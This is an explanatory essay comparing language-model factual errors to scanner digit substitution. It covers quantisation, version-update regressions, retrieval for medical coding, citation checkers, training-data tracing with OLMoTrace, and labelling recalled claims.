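The test should also contain many rare facts. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded models' activations to 4 bits, the odds of losing an answer fell by about half for each additional model that knew it. Once they took this into account, the model's confidence in an answer added almost no information about whether it would be lost. A practical way to build a sensitive test would therefore be to choose questions that the model answers correctly and most other models don't.

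Rarity may matter less for some kinds of fact. Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. However, they counted how often concepts appeared in discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to how often the codes appeared in training text.

The scanners confused digits that have similar shapes, which suggests also testing language models on values that are nearly the same, such as the birthdays of two siblings or the doses of two drugs with similar names. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing give this some support, since models confused two statements more often when they shared more wording. But those experiments didn't compare test sets with and without near-identical values, so we don't know how many more errors adding such values would reveal.

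**Running the test again after quantisation.** Developers often judge a quantised model by its perplexity, which mostly reflects common words. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity ranked settings the same way as the loss of factual accuracy did in 33 of 34 comparisons, but understated the damage. Even at its best setting, each model got 139 to 164 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 44 to 58. They recommend reporting a test of factual knowledge alongside perplexity.

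Even the common 4-bit versions need this check. *Saying, Not Knowing* found significant losses of word definitions in five versions at about 4 bits, all of models with 4 billion weights or fewer. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that quantising weights to 4 bits after training reduced the knowledge stored from about 2 bits per weight to 0.7. In its own experiments, models that used 4-bit arithmetic during training learned rare facts more slowly, and the usual training loss curve didn't show this slowdown.

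A check is worth repeating after a model is updated, because a new version can be better on average and still get wrong what the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 programming problems that the old versions had solved in one test.

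Sheng and Lu found no signal that predicted these failures for every task and update, although prediction would take less work than testing. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence separated new errors from preserved answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main test. But a user can't identify those questions without an answer key, and across all questions the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

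Changing a single fact can also damage others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) teaches a model a new fact, then tests it on facts it knew beforehand, with up to 30 at each of five distances from the updated fact. Distance is the number of links between facts. The paper also uses 50 unrelated questions to check whether the whole model has deteriorated. A company that corrects one fact in a model could check related facts in the same way.

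A test set can also help explain errors if its owner knows which facts were in the training data. Wang and colleagues score taught and untaught facts separately to distinguish poor recall from missing data. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, but a company can if it trains a model further on its own records.

Some of the questions used to test a model should stay private, because published questions can end up in the training text of the next model. That model may then do well on the test without doing any better on other facts. A scanner test page doesn't have this problem, since publishing it doesn't change anyone's scanner.

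### A source in place of a residual

A residual would have corrected the scanner's false 8 to a 6. For a language model, the closest equivalent is *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that this moves facts out of the model's memory and makes finding and verifying them the bottleneck.

The parallel is loose because a decoder applies a residual automatically. With retrieval, the search may find the wrong passage, and the model still has to read the passage and write the answer.

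Born and colleagues measured how much goes wrong at these steps. Their retrieval system worked as follows:

1. The model listed the medical terms in a summary, without codes.
2. A program converted each term into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the five SNOMED names with the most similar lists.
3. The model chose one of the five.

The table compares this with a version in which the models found the terms and wrote the codes from memory. Precision is the share of a model's answers that matched the reference labels.

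| Model | Non-existent codes, from memory | Non-existent codes, with retrieval | Precision, from memory | Precision, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 0% | 72.3% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.9% | 0.02% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5% | 0.02% | 72.2% | 19.6% |

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but about four in five answers were still wrong. The paper also measured the overlap between the stretches of text that the model and the reference assigned to each concept, which was 12% to 15% with retrieval and 5% to 9% from memory. It is therefore unclear whether retrieval made the models less accurate overall, but their answers were clearly still unreliable.

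With retrieval, the model was in much the same position as the JBIG2 encoder. It had to choose from a short list of real codes, so when the right one wasn't on the list, it could only choose a wrong one or decline. The researchers always used five candidates and didn't try to improve the search, so a better search would probably have improved the results. KIRI, an older kind of system that looks terms up in a dictionary, reached 77% precision without inventing any codes, though it had the advantage of training on similar summaries.

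A program can take over some of the steps in which the model might alter a value. Opus and Sonnet each produced one non-existent code even though they were choosing from real ones. If they had given only the number of their choice, from 1 to 5, a program could have inserted the code without error. A program can also compare a quotation with its source character by character. A match proves that the quotation is accurate, but not that it answers the question.

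A longer source isn't necessarily a better one. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues put lists of facts in the prompt and asked about facts near the middle, using wording that didn't match the list. The models made more errors as the lists got longer, even though the prompt contained every answer. Wang and colleagues present this result as similar to the memory limit in their theorem, not as a test of it.

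### Searching for the original

Kriesel could check the faulty scans against a TIFF of the same page, but a language model's claim has no second copy to check against. We can instead search published sources to test whether the claim is true, or search the training text to test whether the model could have seen it.

Some products already search published sources. Google's Gemini app, for example, has an option that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. Citations should be among the easiest claims to check, because large indexes list most published papers. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares automatic citation checkers, reports that the company GPTZero checked all 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and found the 53 with fabricated citations. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported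 that the checker had a significant rate of false alarms.

False alarms matter because most papers contain no fabricated citations. Suppose a checker caught all 53 of those NeurIPS papers but also wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It would flag about 292 papers in total, and fewer than one in five would contain a fabricated citation. Someone therefore has to check each result by hand before accusing an author.

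The matching rule has much the same problems as the scanner's threshold. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes invented titles that resemble those of real papers but fall below its similarity threshold of 0.85. Lowering the threshold could let such titles pass as real, while raising it could reject real references that contain typing errors. *CiteAudit* (2026) includes references with invented or mismatched identifiers, which comparing the wording alone wouldn't reveal.

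**Tracing an answer to the training text.** Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It works like this:

1. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those with the least common combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
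4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The program uses a sorted index to search 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. The match doesn't prove that the statement is true, because the web page might be wrong or the words might mean something else in context. It also doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

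A false sentence can also consist entirely of pieces that match the training data. A person's name and the words "was born on 15 June" may each appear there many times, but never together. Merging matches adds to this problem. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* points out that OLMoTrace can combine two overlapping matches into a highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the data.

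A missing match proves even less, since the model may have learned the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, the tool was much worse than another method at finding the true source, because each new name broke up the match.

Counting matches doesn't solve these problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the words of questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train two small models. On questions without a source passage, the frequency of the question's words was only a weak sign of a correct answer, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Very frequent answers were often wrong, perhaps because the models fell back on familiar phrases.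 Adding word counts to token confidence usually improved detection slightly, for example raising a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions.

Tracing may be more useful for explaining a known error than for finding one. If the training text contains the correct birthday but the model gives another date, that rules out missing data and makes poor storage or failed recall more likely. If the search doesn't find the correct date, the result is less certain, because the date might appear in another format.

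### Labelling recalled claims and requiring lookup

Xerox's warning about character substitution was hard to find and did not identify which characters were wrong. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is easier to find, but it does not identify which claims are wrong either. A more useful label would show whether each claim came from the model's memory or from a source.

Hofer and Böhme propose putting labels for images in the file itself, where journalists and forensic investigators can find them, and in a caption, watermark or icon for the public. Nobody seems to have tested whether labeling recalled claims in a chatbot's answers makes readers more careful.

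The labels would also be hard to assign correctly. The software can determine whether it ran a search, but not whether a particular sentence came from the results or from the model's weights. Asking the model isn't reliable, since its answer could be wrong too. It would be safer to label a claim "looked up" only if a separate check finds it in the source, and to label everything else "recalled".

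The German archiving rule banned the dictionary method altogether. A similar rule for language models would require looking up details that are useless or dangerous when slightly wrong, including digits, names, doses and citations. A program could find most of these by their form and compare each one with a source before the answer reached the user. If it found no source, it would replace the detail with an erasure symbol instead of keeping the model's guess.

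Hofer and Böhme similarly consider neural codecs unready for uses such as public surveillance and self-driving cars. Born and colleagues conclude that language models aren't reliable enough to assign medical codes on their own. Their retrieval experiment also shows the limits of a lookup rule, which would remove nearly all invented codes but would accept a real code for the wrong condition unless the check also compared the code's meaning with the patient's record.

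Compulsory lookup makes answers slower, and it would block some correct ones when the search found no source. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a drug dose than for the year of a film.

### What a scan has and a model lacks

A JBIG2 file contains its complete symbol dictionary, so an investigator who finds a false 8 can use software to list every other place where the decoder pastes the same picture, then compare those places with the paper original. A model's weights contain no such list, so when a model gives one wrong birthday, the only way to find others it has stored badly is to ask it more questions.

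Xerox could also remove pattern matching from its machines and still have working scanners. Language models have no equivalent part to remove, because the same weights hold the grammar, the common facts and the badly stored ones. Looking up a fact avoids relying on the model's memory of it, but doesn't repair that memory.

Finally, a scan can be checked against a single original whose digits don't change. A model's factual claim may have thousands of sources that disagree, or none if the model invented its subject. The right answer can also change over time. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes that Born and colleagues' models wrote from memory were real SNOMED codes that had become inactive. Such a code is out of date even though its check digit is correct and it may match the training text exactly.
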